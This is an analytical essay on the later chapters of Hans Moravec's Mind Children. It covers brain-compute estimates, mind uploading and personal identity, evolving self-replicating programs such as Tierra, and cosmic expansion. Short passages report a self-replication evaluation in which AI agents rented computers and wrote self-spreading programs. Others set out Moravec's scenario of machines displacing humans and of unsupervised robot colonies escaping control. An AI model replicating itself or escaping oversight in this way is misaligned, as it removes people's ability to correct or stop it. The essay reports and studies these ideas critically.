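# The later chapters of Hans Moravec's Mind Children: self-replicating programs, cosmic expansion and simulated worlds

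## The book and the view of mind its last chapters assume

*Mind Children: The Future of Robot and Human Intelligence* is about machines that match and then surpass human intelligence. Its author, Hans Moravec, ran a robotics laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, and Harvard University Press published the book in October 1988. The early chapters are largely about robots and computers. In the later, stranger chapters, Moravec imagines people who move their minds into machines, programs that reproduce without anyone's help, intelligence that spreads outward from the sun, simulations that bring back the dead, and worlds that exist only as computations.

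Most of this depends on two assumptions: that machines will match and then pass the human mind, and that a person is a pattern that could move from one body to another. The second assumption does not follow from the first, since machines might have minds as good as ours even if no human could ever become a machine.

### Moravec and the book

Moravec was born in Austria, grew up in Montreal, and was thirty-nine when the book appeared. His curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, lists a 1980 Stanford PhD for a robot with a television camera. A large computer steered the robot by remote control through cluttered obstacle courses, each of which took about five hours. He had directed Carnegie Mellon's Mobile Robot Laboratory since 1980.

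Those five hours help to explain the book. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalled that his work on computer vision in the early 1970s had persuaded him that computers then were far too weak for the task, and even less able to do the work of a whole nervous system. His thesis adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

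McCarthy later refereed the manuscript for Harvard. In his report, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), he recommended publication, but found the computer history dull and the later chapters more interesting than the earlier ones. He complained that Moravec did not sufficiently acknowledge the wishful thinking in his ideas for building "nanocomputers", and suggested that he expand a chapter called "What am I?".

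The published text runs to fewer than two hundred pages, according to *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's (1989) review in *The New Yorker*. The first chapter opens by forecasting that robots of human intelligence will be common within about fifty years (the opening lines of the French edition appear on LibraryThing's *Mind Children* page), and part of it discusses how hard it is to give a robot sight. A history of computing power follows, with a projection of the trend. A reader review reproduced on the page *Mind children* places the "post-biological" world in chapters 3 to 6. Moravec has a period of symbiosis precede it, in which people wear computer glasses and act at a distance through robot proxies (Kirkus Reviews, 1988). He discusses personal identity on pages 116 to 122, according to the references in *Uploading*, a hostile essay by Filiss. The later chapters also cover computer viruses,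 the dead, the cosmos and simulated worlds.

### Ten trillion instructions per second

To estimate how much computing a brain does, Moravec worked out what a computer would need to do the work of the retina, the major part of the nervous system that scientists understood best. He gives the calculation in *After Life* (1989), an article he adapted from the book.

The retina is a sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, half a millimetre thick. About 100 million light-sensitive cells feed it. A million ganglion cells carry its results down the optic nerve, and each of them reports on one small patch of the image, about ten times a second, whether there is (say) an edge or a movement there. Computer vision programs need at least 100 instructions to produce one such result. So the retina does the work of

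1,000,000 results × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 1 billion instructions per second,

which was about the speed of the Cray 2, then the fastest commercial supercomputer. To get from the retina to the brain Moravec needed a multiplier, and there were two candidates, far apart. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. He settled on 10,000 as a compromise (it is the geometric mean of the two) and arrived at ten trillion instructions per second.

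That multiplier is the uncertain part of the calculation. Scaling by neuron count alone would have given one trillion, and scaling by volume alone a hundred trillion. Moravec proposed both figures at other times. In the 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got about one trillion. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an extract from his next book, he scaled by volume and got a hundred trillion. In 2004 he recalled that the 1988 figure had come from neuron count, but this does not fit the article, where neuron count would give a tenth of that figure.

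Moravec based his timetable on a second trend, the falling cost of computing, which he reckoned had dropped a thousandfold every twenty years since the beginning of the twentieth century. Ten trillion instructions per second was about a million times what a desk computer could do, so at that rate desk computers would reach it in forty years. Supercomputers needed only a 10,000-fold increase, which he expected in "a little over twenty" years, though his own rate gives about twenty-seven.

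Recent estimates are higher than Moravec's. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second would be enough to match the brain, which is a hundred times Moravec's figure if one ignores the difference in units. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still uses that number, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ and acknowledges that there is no standard answer. If computing power grows a thousandfold every twenty years, needing a hundred times more of it would delay Moravec's forecast by only about thirteen years. It would be a much bigger problem for the forecast if McCarthy was right that computing power was not the main thing missing.

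Moravec expected the software to come from robotics, in an order that loosely repeats the evolution of animals. First comes conditioning. A program receives messages of success and trouble, keeps a statistical record of what preceded them, and steers the robot towards success and away from trouble. Next comes a simulator of the world, ready perhaps by 2020, in which a robot can fall down imaginary stairs and learn to avoid real ones. By about 2030 the robot industry could adopt reasoning programs from conventional AI and combine them with the simulator. The early part of this programme fell behind schedule almost at once. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* he conceded that there were still no mobile utility robots to help around the house.

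Leithauser had a different complaint, that Moravec names the two kinds of message "pleasure" and "pain" and soon drops the quotation marks. Leithauser thought this passed over the most contested question in the field, whether human life includes anything that machines can never duplicate. He was right that the book needs an answer, though not every part of it needs the same one. A machine that does whatever people do could displace them even if it feels nothing. Whether it feels anything becomes urgent only when a person proposes to transfer their mind into it.

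Moravec calls this displacement a genetic takeover, in which one carrier of heredity replaces another. *After Life* starts with DNA, about a billion bits of it for a human being, assembled by trial and error over three billion years. Evolution then produced nervous systems that learn, which is quicker because an animal can try something new without growing a new body. Language let humans pass on what they had learned, and books and machines sped up the process again. This culture still needs people to sustain it, but it will not once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves. DNA, in a phrase Leithauser quotes from the book, "will find itself out of a job".

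Kirkus Reviews assured its readers that robots would not take over in Moravec's future. This is hard to reconcile with a line that a LibraryThing reader quotes from the book, about a human race "swept away by the tide of cultural change". In the book, the machines take over after a stage of symbiosis. For able machines to take over, they must also compete with people for something, and people must be unable or unwilling to stop them. One of the reviewers in *Mind children* thought that Moravec relies on economic competition as the driving force and considers the result inevitable.

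### Pattern identity and body identity

*Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), an essay Moravec wrote for a symposium at Yale, presents mind transfer as a way to keep up with superintelligent machines. He says he means it as a real and desirable possibility as well as a thought experiment. In the version of the operation in *Mind Children*, a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain, writes a program that behaves like the layer, and gives the patient a button that switches between the two. When the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the tissue and moves to the next layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer.

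Moravec's estimate of ten trillion operations per second doesn't apply to the surgeon's program, because it was for a program that does the brain's job, not one that reproduces the brain's own workings. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) cites a range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for reproducing those workings. The range is wide because nobody yet knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs.

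Moravec holds that a person is the pattern and the process in the head and body, and that the matter carrying them is incidental. He calls this view *pattern identity*: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly." He contrasts it with *body identity*, the view that a person survives only if the same body does, with no break in the continuity of its matter. On that view, whoever wakes up in the new body after the operation is not the patient, even if they talk like the patient and remember the patient's childhood.

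Moravec tests the two views on a matter transmitter, a science fiction device that works like a fax machine for solid objects. It scans a traveller atom by atom, removing each atom as it goes, and sends the description to a receiver, which assembles the same arrangement from a local supply of atoms. If there is only one receiver, the person who steps out is indistinguishable from the traveller. A believer in body identity has to call the transmitter an execution device, and Moravec remarks that such a person might as well save money and use a gas chamber. According to pattern identity, the traveller has simply travelled, because the pattern passed from the old body into the beam and then into a new body without ever ceasing to exist.

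If the receiver is left switched off, the traveller is dead, as Moravec says. But the transmitter did exactly the same thing to the traveller as before, so a defender of body identity will ask how it can have killed in one case and not in the other. Moravec raises this question and never quite returns to it. An answer follows from a rule he states elsewhere in the essay, that you are not dead until the last copy is erased. By that rule, the dismantling is harmless and the loss of the signal is fatal. This is consistent, but oddly, if a distant receiver picked up the signal a century later, the traveller would turn out not to have died. Whether the machine killed anyone today could therefore depend on what somebody builds in a hundred years.

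With two receivers, two people step out, and Moravec considers both of them the real traveller. He compares a person to the message "I am not jelly", which passes through a keyboard and wires into thousands of printed books and is still one message. But a person is also a process, and two running copies soon have different experiences, so for Moravec the time since arrival matters. If one of the two is killed at the moment of arrival, he holds that nobody has died, since everything the traveller might have done is still possible. Killing one after both have lived for a year would be the murder of a unique human being. Between these cases it is a matter of degree, and he thinks the point at which one person becomes two is about as hard to fix as the point at which a fetus becomes a person.

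"The same person" cannot have its usual meaning here. If the traveller is identical with both the woman who steps out in Boston and the woman who steps out in Denver, then those two women are identical with each other. Yet a year later, by Moravec's own account, they are two people, and neither has died or been replaced. Messages don't raise this problem because a message is a type, which can have many instances at once, but people ordinarily take themselves to be instances.

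Moravec fairly states the objection that the copy is someone else, a "self-deluded imposter" whose happy life is no comfort to the person destroyed to make it. The objection is hardest to resist when the scan does no damage. Imagine that a technician tells a man who has just been scanned that his copy is awake and well next door, then prepares to give him a lethal injection. Few people would agree to it. Moravec discusses a similar case, in which a person with a recent backup faces death. He calls the fear an "evolutionary hangover" from a time when everyone had only one copy, and thinks it as out of place as fear of flying. But evolution would have given us that fear whether or not it was reasonable, so its origin cannot settle whether the scanned man has something to lose. Filiss thinks he plainly does, since uploading destroys an individual and replaces him with a "reasonable facsimile".

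A familiar defense of pattern identity is that bodies replace their matter anyway. An essay in Nautilus points out that if a person were simply the matter of their childhood body, no adult would still be the person who started school. This is a good argument against anyone who ties a person to particular atoms, but not against body identity as Moravec defines it, which requires only continuity. An ordinary body keeps that continuity because it replaces its atoms a few at a time, while the transmitter breaks it.

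The brain operation is harder for the objector to answer because the replacement is also gradual. The patient stays awake throughout and never loses a train of thought, and no layer seems to be the one whose replacement killed the patient. That may not show that the patient survives, since removing a single grain never seems to end a heap of sand, yet removing enough of them does.

I think the best reply concedes the point about identity.

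A defender can reply that neither woman is strictly the traveller, but that strict identity was never what mattered. On this view, people who want to survive want someone to be there tomorrow with their memories, plans and attachments, and the transmitter provides at least one such person. The philosopher Derek Parfit had already made this argument famous when Moravec's book came out. It removes the contradiction over the two receivers, and it fits Moravec's remarks about backups, where a slightly out-of-date copy saves most of you. But it gives up the assurance Moravec wanted, that the person who comes out of the machine is *me*, so the man in the chair can accept the whole argument and still ask what happens to him.

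In the 1986 essay Moravec applies his idea of a person as a pattern to cases far removed from any body. A computer might move a simulated mind among its processors from moment to moment, or rewrite the program so thoroughly that one event in the original survives only as a correlation between distant machines at different times. He thinks the person would remain intact, since "soul is in the mathematical equivalence". (The 1986 manuscript of the book probably included some of this too, since McCarthy corrected Gauss's first name in it, and the essay uses Gauss as an example of a computational short cut.) Moravec then asks whether a mind needs hardware at all. If a book contained a complete description of a person, that person's future experiences would be implicit in the description, and perhaps they would feel the same as if a machine had computed them. He admits he is not prepared to take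 the idea further for now. It conflicts with his definition of a person as a pattern *and a process*, because no process is running in a closed book.

Moravec also did not think that pattern identity would make anyone permanent. He argued that a mind living for ages among competitors has to keep adapting to them, and will trade its memories and skills for better ones until little of the original remains. Filiss cited a 1993 essay in which Moravec described minds so changed that nobody could consider them human, and thought it refuted pattern identity. But Moravec had already accepted that minds would change this much in 1986, when he wrote that in the very long run it makes no difference whether our machines carry on our heritage alone or in partnership with transcriptions of ourselves, because the same competition will shape both into the same thing.

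## Self-replicating programs as a new kind of wildlife

The genetic takeover requires machines clever enough to maintain and build themselves. *Mind Children* also describes a digital wildlife of programs that need no cleverness at first. They copy themselves from computer to computer and evolve there without anyone's help.

The argument applies Darwin's theory of natural selection to software. Some programs copy themselves, and the copies occasionally differ from the original in ways that their own copies inherit. Computers have limited memory and processor time, so not every copy can keep running. Variants that copy themselves faster, or that people find harder to delete, will become more common, and after enough rounds of copying and selection the world will contain software that nobody designed.

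Nobody disputes that programs can copy themselves or that computers are finite. The weak premise is variation, because some of the altered copies must still run and a few must do better than the original. A random change to an ordinary program is far more likely to break it than to improve it, and engineers work hard to make computers copy exactly.

A program can spread widely without being wildlife in Moravec's sense. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes a virus as a segment of code that copies itself into other programs and runs when they run. A worm runs on its own and travels between machines over a network. People write both, sometimes with good intentions. The first worms, which John Shoch and Jon Hupp described at Xerox in 1982, delivered mail and shut off idle workstations. The Internet Worm clogged thousands of machines in November 1988, a month after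 Moravec's book came out, but it only copied itself and did not evolve.

A program that starts copying itself because of a fault has no author, but it may be just as incapable of improvement as one written to replicate. Moravec's forecast depends on a population of programs that vary and pass their variations on to their copies.

### The ARPAnet failures

Moravec's example of an accident comes from the ARPAnet, the US Defense Department network that preceded the internet. Minicomputers called IMPs (Interface Message Processors) relayed its traffic and regularly reported the state of their lines to one another. According to a LibraryThing reader, the book describes a 1972 breakdown in which a spontaneous error in a piece of data, a "mutation", infected the whole network.

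It is unclear which breakdown this was. McQuillan's *Software checksumming in the IMP and network reliability* (1973), the best early record, describes a fault discovered in 1971. The IMP at Harvard had faulty memory, and its routing messages sometimes went out as all zeroes. To neighbouring IMPs, the zeroes indicated that Harvard could reach every destination with no delay. Once this false information had spread, Harvard looked like the best route to everywhere, and the network was "in a shambles".

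Later accounts differ in the details. Gregory Rawlins's *Moths to the Flame* has a machine in Los Angeles advertising a negative delivery cost in 1972. In a mailing-list reply (*Somebody probably asked before*, 2023), the internet pioneer Vint Cerf remembered an IMP that reported being zero hops from all the others, and wrote "harvard?" with a question mark. McQuillan's version deserves the most trust because he wrote it within about two years of the event. If Moravec's date is roughly right, he probably meant the Harvard failure or one very like it.

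The reader's description better fits a later collapse. In the Harvard case, the bad message caused the neighbours to miscalculate, and their errors spread. On October 27, 1980, a corrupted message itself kept spreading through the network. The book or its reader may have given this failure the earlier date.

Eric Rosen, an engineer at the firm that ran the network's control centre, explained the 1980 collapse in *Vulnerabilities of Network Control Protocols* (1981). Each IMP numbered its status messages from 0 to 63, then started again at 0. When an IMP received a message, it compared the number with that of the last message it had accepted from the same sender. It discarded the message if it was older, and otherwise stored it and sent it to all its neighbours, including the one it had come from. A new message normally reached the whole network in about a tenth of a second.

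Because the numbers wrap around, the larger number is not always the newer one. The rule was that if two numbers differed by 32 or less, the larger was newer, and if they differed by more than 32, the smaller was newer, since the count had presumably started again. The engineers who examined the stricken machines found their memories full of messages from a single sender, IMP 50, with only three numbers among them:

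44 counts as newer than 40 because 44 − 40 = 4, 40 counts as newer than 8 because 40 − 8 = 32, and 8 counts as newer than 44 because 44 − 8 = 36.

An IMP that had accepted number 8 would therefore accept 40 and pass it on, then do the same with 44, and then with 8 again. IMP 50 was not connected by then, but the messages circulated indefinitely and left the IMPs little time for anything else.

Under normal operation the three messages could not have existed together, since an IMP could issue no more than a dozen a minute and would have needed two or three minutes to get from 8 to 40. Rosen found the explanation by writing the numbers in binary, where 44 is 101100, 40 is 101000 and 8 is 001000. Changing a single 1 to a 0 turns 44 into 40, and changing another turns 40 into 8. The messages were identical apart from their numbers, so there had probably been only one message, number 44, which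 faulty hardware had corrupted twice. The IMPs checked messages for errors in transit, but when an IMP had to resend one, it rebuilt the message from tables in its memory, and it did not check those tables every time it used them.

The recovery resembled treating an infection. A restarted IMP worked well until the engineers reconnected it, when it picked up the bad messages from its neighbours again. Restarting every IMP at once would have fixed the network instantly, but the engineers could control distant IMPs only through the failed network. Instead they spent hours distributing a patch that made each IMP ignore anything from IMP 50.

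Their permanent fix was to change "32 or less" to "less than 32". Then 40 no longer counts as newer than 8, and the network settles on 8. Rosen would not guarantee that nothing similar could happen again. He was right to be careful, because messages numbered 0, 21 and 43 would still keep replacing one another under the new rule, though only a stranger fault would produce them.

This was a real accidental replicator, and it got past a safeguard meant to stop the routing process from overloading the network. The safeguard limited issuing messages to a dozen a minute, but the IMPs were only relaying them. It is a much weaker example of evolution. The message contained no instructions, so the IMPs' own software did all the copying. It mutated only twice, and none of the three versions drove out the others.

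The engineers' response also weakens Moravec's argument. After the Harvard failure, they added an error check to routing messages. Two years later, McQuillan reports, they extended the checks to all packets because they suspected hardware faults around Washington. In 1981 Rosen expected a new model of IMP to correct any single-bit error automatically. Network operators treat mutation as a fault and keep reducing it, so wildlife that depended on accidental errors to evolve would have fewer and fewer of them.

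### Sex and cooperation

The same LibraryThing reader reports that Moravec expected digital wildlife to reproduce sexually, because this is the best way to produce the variety needed to fill the niches of its new world. For example, one program might have a change that makes it copy faster, and another a change that hides it from its users. If the two can mix their code, one of their offspring may get both changes at once, whereas with copying alone a single line of descent would have to acquire both itself.

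Others shared Moravec's view. In September 1987 he spoke at the first workshop on artificial life, at Los Alamos, where the computer scientist John Holland presented a statistical comparison of mutation with recombination, the mixing of two parents' genes. According to Yaeger's *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos* (1987), Holland found that recombination produced most of the adaptation, while mutation mainly guarded against dead ends. But Holland's result does not show that recombination works on arbitrary programs. Half of one program joined to half of another will usually not run, so recombination faces the same difficulty as mutation.

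The reader also says that Moravec played a robotic version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game that the political scientist Robert Axelrod had used to study cooperation. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In Axelrod's scoring, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, so two rational players end up with 1 point each when they could have had 3.

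Repeating the game changes this. Axelrod invited people to submit programs that would play one another over many rounds, and the winner was one of the simplest, tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Suppose each round has a probability *w* of being followed by another. Against tit for tat, a player who always cooperates can expect a total of 3/(1 − *w*) points. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an expected total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Always cooperating does at least as well as always defecting if *w* is at least one half. If *w* is at least two thirds, no strategy does better against tit for tat than always cooperating.

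Moravec concluded that robots would find it in their interest to cooperate with one another, though not necessarily with us. That is true among robots only if they expect to meet again and can recognise each other. A program that copies itself into a machine and moves on may never come back, so it may gain more by defecting, as in a one-round prisoner's dilemma. Tit for tat gives robots the same reason to cooperate with people, as long as people own the machines and can retaliate by switching them off. Robots would lose that reason if they stopped needing us, which the genetic takeover would bring about.

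### Are viruses alive?

By 1990 thousands of computers contained programs that copied themselves, and researchers were arguing over whether these programs were already alive. In *Artificial Life: The Coming Evolution* (1990), the physicist Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin predicted that a new class of organisms would appear within fifty to a hundred years. Humans would design them at first, but the organisms would then evolve into something else. Farmer and Belin thought this would probably be the most significant event since the appearance of human beings.

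Farmer and Belin checked computer viruses against a list of the properties of living things. A virus is a pattern, it reproduces, it stores a description of itself, it responds to its surroundings, and its parts depend on one another. It has no metabolism of its own, but it uses the computer's, much as a biological virus uses a cell's. They had doubts only about whether viruses can survive changes to their code and whether they evolve.

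Spafford went through the same list and concluded that viruses are not alive. He pointed out that the computer does the copying, so saying that a virus reproduces is like saying that the blueprints for a Xerox machine can reproduce. He also did not think that a virus has a metabolism, since a computer uses the same amount of power whether it is running a virus or a game.

These two objections would also apply to biology, since a biological virus leaves the copying and the energy supply to its host, and DNA by itself does no more than a blueprint does. Moravec's forecast depends on computer viruses evolving, whether or not they are alive, and the two sides agreed on the facts about their evolution. Many viruses existed in several variants, and some in more than a dozen, but programmers had apparently written the variants to get past antivirus software or to do a different kind of damage. Polymorphic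 viruses altered themselves with each copy, but they changed only their appearance, to avoid recognition, and used a method their programmers had supplied. The closest match to Moravec's prediction was a pair of Macintosh virus strains that sometimes combined into a form unlike either parent, though the new form usually could not reproduce.

Selection still operates when people write the variants, which may give Moravec some support, but the process is closer to breeding than to wildlife. Antivirus software removes some viruses, and virus writers build on the survivors. Farmer and Belin expected something similar. They thought artificial organisms would evolve very rapidly because their reproduction would be partly under conscious control. Spafford noted that existing viruses would continue to spread for years even if nobody wrote another one. They would spread unchanged, though, while antivirus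 software improved.

He also doubted that a virus could ever evolve by itself. He thought such a program would have to be many orders of magnitude larger than most of the programs it infected, and probably larger than the operating system. By the time he published this, a biologist had already produced very small programs that evolved on a computer the biologist had designed for them.

### Programs that did evolve

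The 1987 workshop drew about 160 scientists. Its organiser, Chris Langton, believed that life is a process that could be separated from its molecular "wetware" and run in another medium. Moravec believed much the same of persons. His talk, which appeared in the proceedings as *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* (1989), was more about culture and robots than wildlife. Yaeger, who attended for Apple, noted that it ended with a forecast of when computers would reach human intelligence, much like the one in the book.

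Several speakers showed simulated creatures that evolved, but Yaeger saw the same limitation in all of them. The programmer had decided in advance which genes were possible and what each would do, so evolution could only select among combinations of those genes. Richard Dawkins, who demonstrated drawings that users could breed on a screen, admitted that he had run into the same problem. Yaeger wrote that nobody at the workshop could suggest a way around it.

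One candidate was Core War, a game in which two programs share the memory of a simulated computer and each tries to stop the other from running. A program's genes are its instructions, and their effects depend on what the machine does with them. Farmer and Belin describe VENUS, a system that the physicist Steen Rasmussen and his colleagues adapted from the game. Programs in VENUS could mutate, and each memory location received a steady supply of the "resources" they needed to run. When the supply was plentiful, primitive self-copying programs emerged from a partly random starting mixture.

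Thomas Ray, an ecologist who had worked on tropical vines, wanted to start with a program that already copied itself. He tells the story in *How I created life in a virtual universe* (1993). When he visited Los Alamos in 1989, Langton, Farmer and others warned him that computer languages were too brittle and that random mutations would produce only junk. Ray thought the same objection should apply to DNA, where most mutations also do no good, and he went home to design a more forgiving machine language. When his simulated computer, Tierra, reached a meaningless instruction, it went on to the next one instead of crashing. He then wrote an ancestor program 80 instructions long and ran it on January 3, 1990, with random errors to supply the mutations.

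Parasites appeared on the first night, though he had expected to spend years improving the design. They were short programs that had lost part of their copying code and used a neighbour's instead. They multiplied until they crowded out the host programs they depended on, then declined, and the hosts recovered. Some hosts became immune, and some parasites found ways past the immunity. Then hosts appeared that let a parasite copy itself once before diverting it into copying the host, which drove the parasites to extinction.

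Once only relatives were left around them, the surviving programs in Tierra came to depend on one another to reproduce, and a new kind of parasite, which Ray calls cheaters, exploited this dependence. Moravec's reasoning from tit for tat is of little help here, because the programs cooperated because they were kin, and nothing had punished defection.

Moravec's expectation about sex was more accurate. When Ray turned off mutation to stop evolution, the programs kept evolving because they had been mixing their code without his knowledge.

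Tierra shows that copying, heritable variation and limited room are enough to produce software that nobody designed, and it refutes the general claim that machine code is too brittle to evolve. It does not show that such software will appear on the computers people use, because Ray needed a special language, a steady supply of errors and an ancestor he had written himself. The direction of evolution is also less impressive than the variety of programs suggests. One later replicator needed only 22 instructions, about a quarter of the ancestor's length, so it could reproduce much faster. Selection favored smaller programs, which falls short of producing the new world of niches that Moravec imagined.

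Later work showed that self-replicating programs can arise without an ancestor written by a person. In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google filled a simulated environment with short random programs, joined them in pairs, ran each pair as one program that could overwrite itself, and separated them again. Self-replicating programs tended to arise and take over, even though the researchers did not reward copying, and even when they added no random mutations. Replicators did not arise in every programming language they tried.

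The variation premise looks different now that language models can write code. A model can edit a program in ways that are likely to leave it working, so the program no longer needs a machine like Tierra that tolerates random changes. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) used a language model to evolve a succession of Core War programs, each of which had to defeat its predecessors. The programs became better at beating human-written opponents they had not been evolved against, and separate runs converged on similar behaviour. The model took the place of the programmers in Spafford's account, although people still ran the contest and decided what counted as winning.

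An AI agent that could both copy itself and rewrite its own code would depend even less on people. In 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute tested the skills needed for self-replication in *RepliBench*. On 15 of 20 task families, the best model had a better than 50% chance of succeeding within ten attempts. The models could rent computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running for long. Those models are now well over a year old, so the results are a poor guide to current models' abilities.

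Such an agent would also support part of Spafford's guess. The viruses he studied were between 200 and 4,000 bytes long, while a large language model takes up hundreds of billions of bytes. It is far bigger than most programs and operating systems around it, and far fewer computers could run it.

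## Minds spreading through the cosmos and reconstructing the dead

A mind that runs as a program can travel as a signal. In *After Life*, Moravec imagines a traveller who finds life on a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a collapsed star. The traveller builds a robot out of neutron matter on the surface, beams a copy of their mind into it, and later beams the mind home. Because nuclear reactions are about a million times faster than chemical ones, the copy might think a million times faster, and the body left at home could wake a minute later with a year's worth of new memories.

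That minute excludes the journey, which would take hundreds of years even by laser, because the nearest known neutron stars are hundreds of light years away. A signal also needs a receiver, so machines must first travel to any new place at less than the speed of light. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) describes organisations of robots that settle new territory and rebuild it. As the frontier shrinks, they compete by making better use of the matter they already have, until everything that happens in the settled part of the universe is a meaningful computation. He calls that part a cyberspace.

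A returning traveller could merge the copy's memories with those of a version who had stayed at home, labelling each memory with the body it came from. Two different people could do the same. In *After Life*, people trade skills and memories this way. Nobody can hold all of civilization's knowledge, so they keep trading until each remembers mostly other people's experiences. Dolphins, elephants and perhaps giant squid join in, and the simplest organisms contribute their DNA. The passage in the book, as Leithauser quotes it, ends with "a supercivilization, the synthesis of all solar-system life", which spreads outward from the sun "converting nonlife into mind".

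In the 1989 article, Moravec goes on to describe a meeting with another such civilization. He suggests a negotiated merger, which would require only a way for the two to translate each other's memories, and thinks the process might eventually turn the whole universe into one thinking entity. In a 2021 model of rapidly expanding civilizations, the economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues estimated that ours, if it becomes one, would meet another in 200 million to two billion years.

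Translation may be the easy part of a merger. Both sides would also have to prefer merging to taking the other's territory, and they might not if they have spent millions of years competing for matter. Distance would also make it harder for the parts of a universal mind to think together, especially if they think fast. A message to the nearest star and back takes about eight and a half years, which a mind running a thousand times faster than ours would experience as 8,500. Moravec noticed in 1992 that faster thought makes fixed places seem to grow farther apart, but he did not apply this to the universal mind.

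### Would the survivors all end up alike?

Moravec expected competition to make human and machine descendants end up the same. In the 1986 essay, he compares existence to a "cosmic Olympic games" in which the standards keep rising, so any surviving lineage arrives at forms it could have reached from many other starting points.

*Pigs in Cyberspace* describes how this might happen to a human. Programs in the cyberspace pay for memory and processing time by selling their work. A human mind has extra costs because it needs a simulated body and surroundings translated into familiar objects, with accounting entries shown as coins or gold, for instance. Moravec compares it to someone in a deep diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins. To save money, the human drops the body simulation and the parts of the mind that interpret the senses, then buys replacements for some inner mental processes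 from the AIs. Each purchase makes sense, but the changes eventually leave nothing human in the mind.

Competition doesn't always make competitors alike. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because that shape helps them swim fast, but oaks and beetles share a forest and remain very different. The market Moravec describes includes banks, agents, engineers and artists, and he allows that a few humans might make a living from human-flavoured art. So even under relentless competition, the descendants of humans and of machines could take up different trades and stay different.

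The competition also may not have to be relentless. Selection works when some variants spread at the expense of others. If a civilization guaranteed each member a fixed share of memory and stopped anyone from taking more, an inefficient human mind would survive as well as a streamlined one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2004 that a "singleton", a single authority able to settle such matters for everyone, might be the only way to keep evolution from eliminating much of what people value.

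Moravec wanted something similar for robots, at least on Earth. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 profile for *Wired*, Platt asked him what would stop robot-run companies from cheating. Moravec proposed laws built into their programs, police action against rogues, and forced break-ups of companies that grew dangerously large. He agreed that the system was unstable and described how it would fail. A company would go out of business, its research division in space would carry on unsupervised, and the result would be "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

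So the conclusion of the 1986 essay would be hard to avoid, though not impossible. The rules would have to be in force before the first independent colony left, and every colony would have to take them along. Hanson argued in 1998 that selection among interstellar colonists favors those who spread fastest, whatever they sacrifice to do it. Those colonists would also be farthest from any authority, whose orders could take thousands of years to reach them.

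### How many people would fit

Moravec estimated what a converted universe could hold. He allowed 10¹⁵ bits for a human brain and a thousand times more for the body and its surroundings, or 10¹⁸ bits a person. A city of a million people then takes 10²⁴ bits. He put the number of atoms in the solar system at 10⁵⁶ and assumed that every hundred of them could store one bit:

10⁵⁶ atoms ÷ 100 atoms per bit = 10⁵⁴ bits

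10⁵⁴ bits ÷ 10²⁴ bits per city = 10³⁰ cities

With 10¹¹ stars in a galaxy and 10¹¹ galaxies, the visible universe would have room for 10⁵² cities. Moravec prints 10⁵¹, but his factors give ten times that. He considered a hundred atoms per bit conservative, because a calculation by the physicist Jacob Bekenstein suggested that something with the mass and volume of a single hydrogen atom could store at most about a megabyte.

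Moravec's count of atoms is about right, though a little low, if it includes the sun, which holds nearly all of them. A civilization that left its star alone would have only about a hundredth as many atoms as he counted.

A bigger problem is that Moravec counted only storage. By his own definition a person is a process as well as a pattern, and a process needs energy. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*, a 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying space settlement, based its estimate on energy. It assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second and that a human mind needs 10¹⁷, so each star could support 10²⁵ people at once. Moravec's 10³⁰ cities hold 10³⁶ people. On Bostrom's figures, a hundred billion of them would be in storage for every one running.

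The two also drew different lessons from their large numbers. Moravec wrote in 1986 that since change is inevitable, we should embrace it. Bostrom calculated that we lose 10³⁸ potential lives for each century we delay settling our local supercluster of galaxies. He still concluded that safety matters far more than speed, because cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

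In 1998 two teams of astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Because of this, a ship that left today at almost the speed of light could reach only about one in twenty of the galaxies we can see. This reduces the 10⁵² cities to about 5 × 10⁵⁰, coincidentally close to the figure Moravec printed by mistake.

Losing 95% of the total hardly matters to an estimate this rough. The accelerating expansion of the universe is a much bigger problem for the idea of a universal mind, because it also separates the galaxies that settlers do reach. Within a hundred billion years or so, it will put everything outside our own small group of galaxies permanently out of contact, and the minds in each group would then have to think separately.

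### Bringing back the dead

Mind Children covers reconstructing the dead on pages 122 and 123, right after its discussion of personal identity. A critical post in The New Atlantis quotes these pages and describes three cases. A completely recorded mind can be run again. If the record is partial, the missing parts might come from the person's genetic code, film, handwriting, medical records and the memories of associates. For cases with no record, Moravec looks to archaeology. Archaeologists already draw plausible conclusions from pottery shards and X-rays of mummies, and he argues that superintelligent ones, with instruments that could measure deeply buried objects atom by atom, should be able to reconstruct the long dead "in near-perfect detail at any stage of their life".

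In a passage that Leithauser quotes, Moravec imagines an immense simulator made out of "a superdense neutron star". It models the Earth's whole surface at the scale of atoms, runs time forwards and backwards, and produces different plausible histories by making different random choices at key points. Moravec considers the people in it as real as we are, though imprisoned. We could visit them through a puppet body inside the simulation, or bring them out by connecting their minds to robots.

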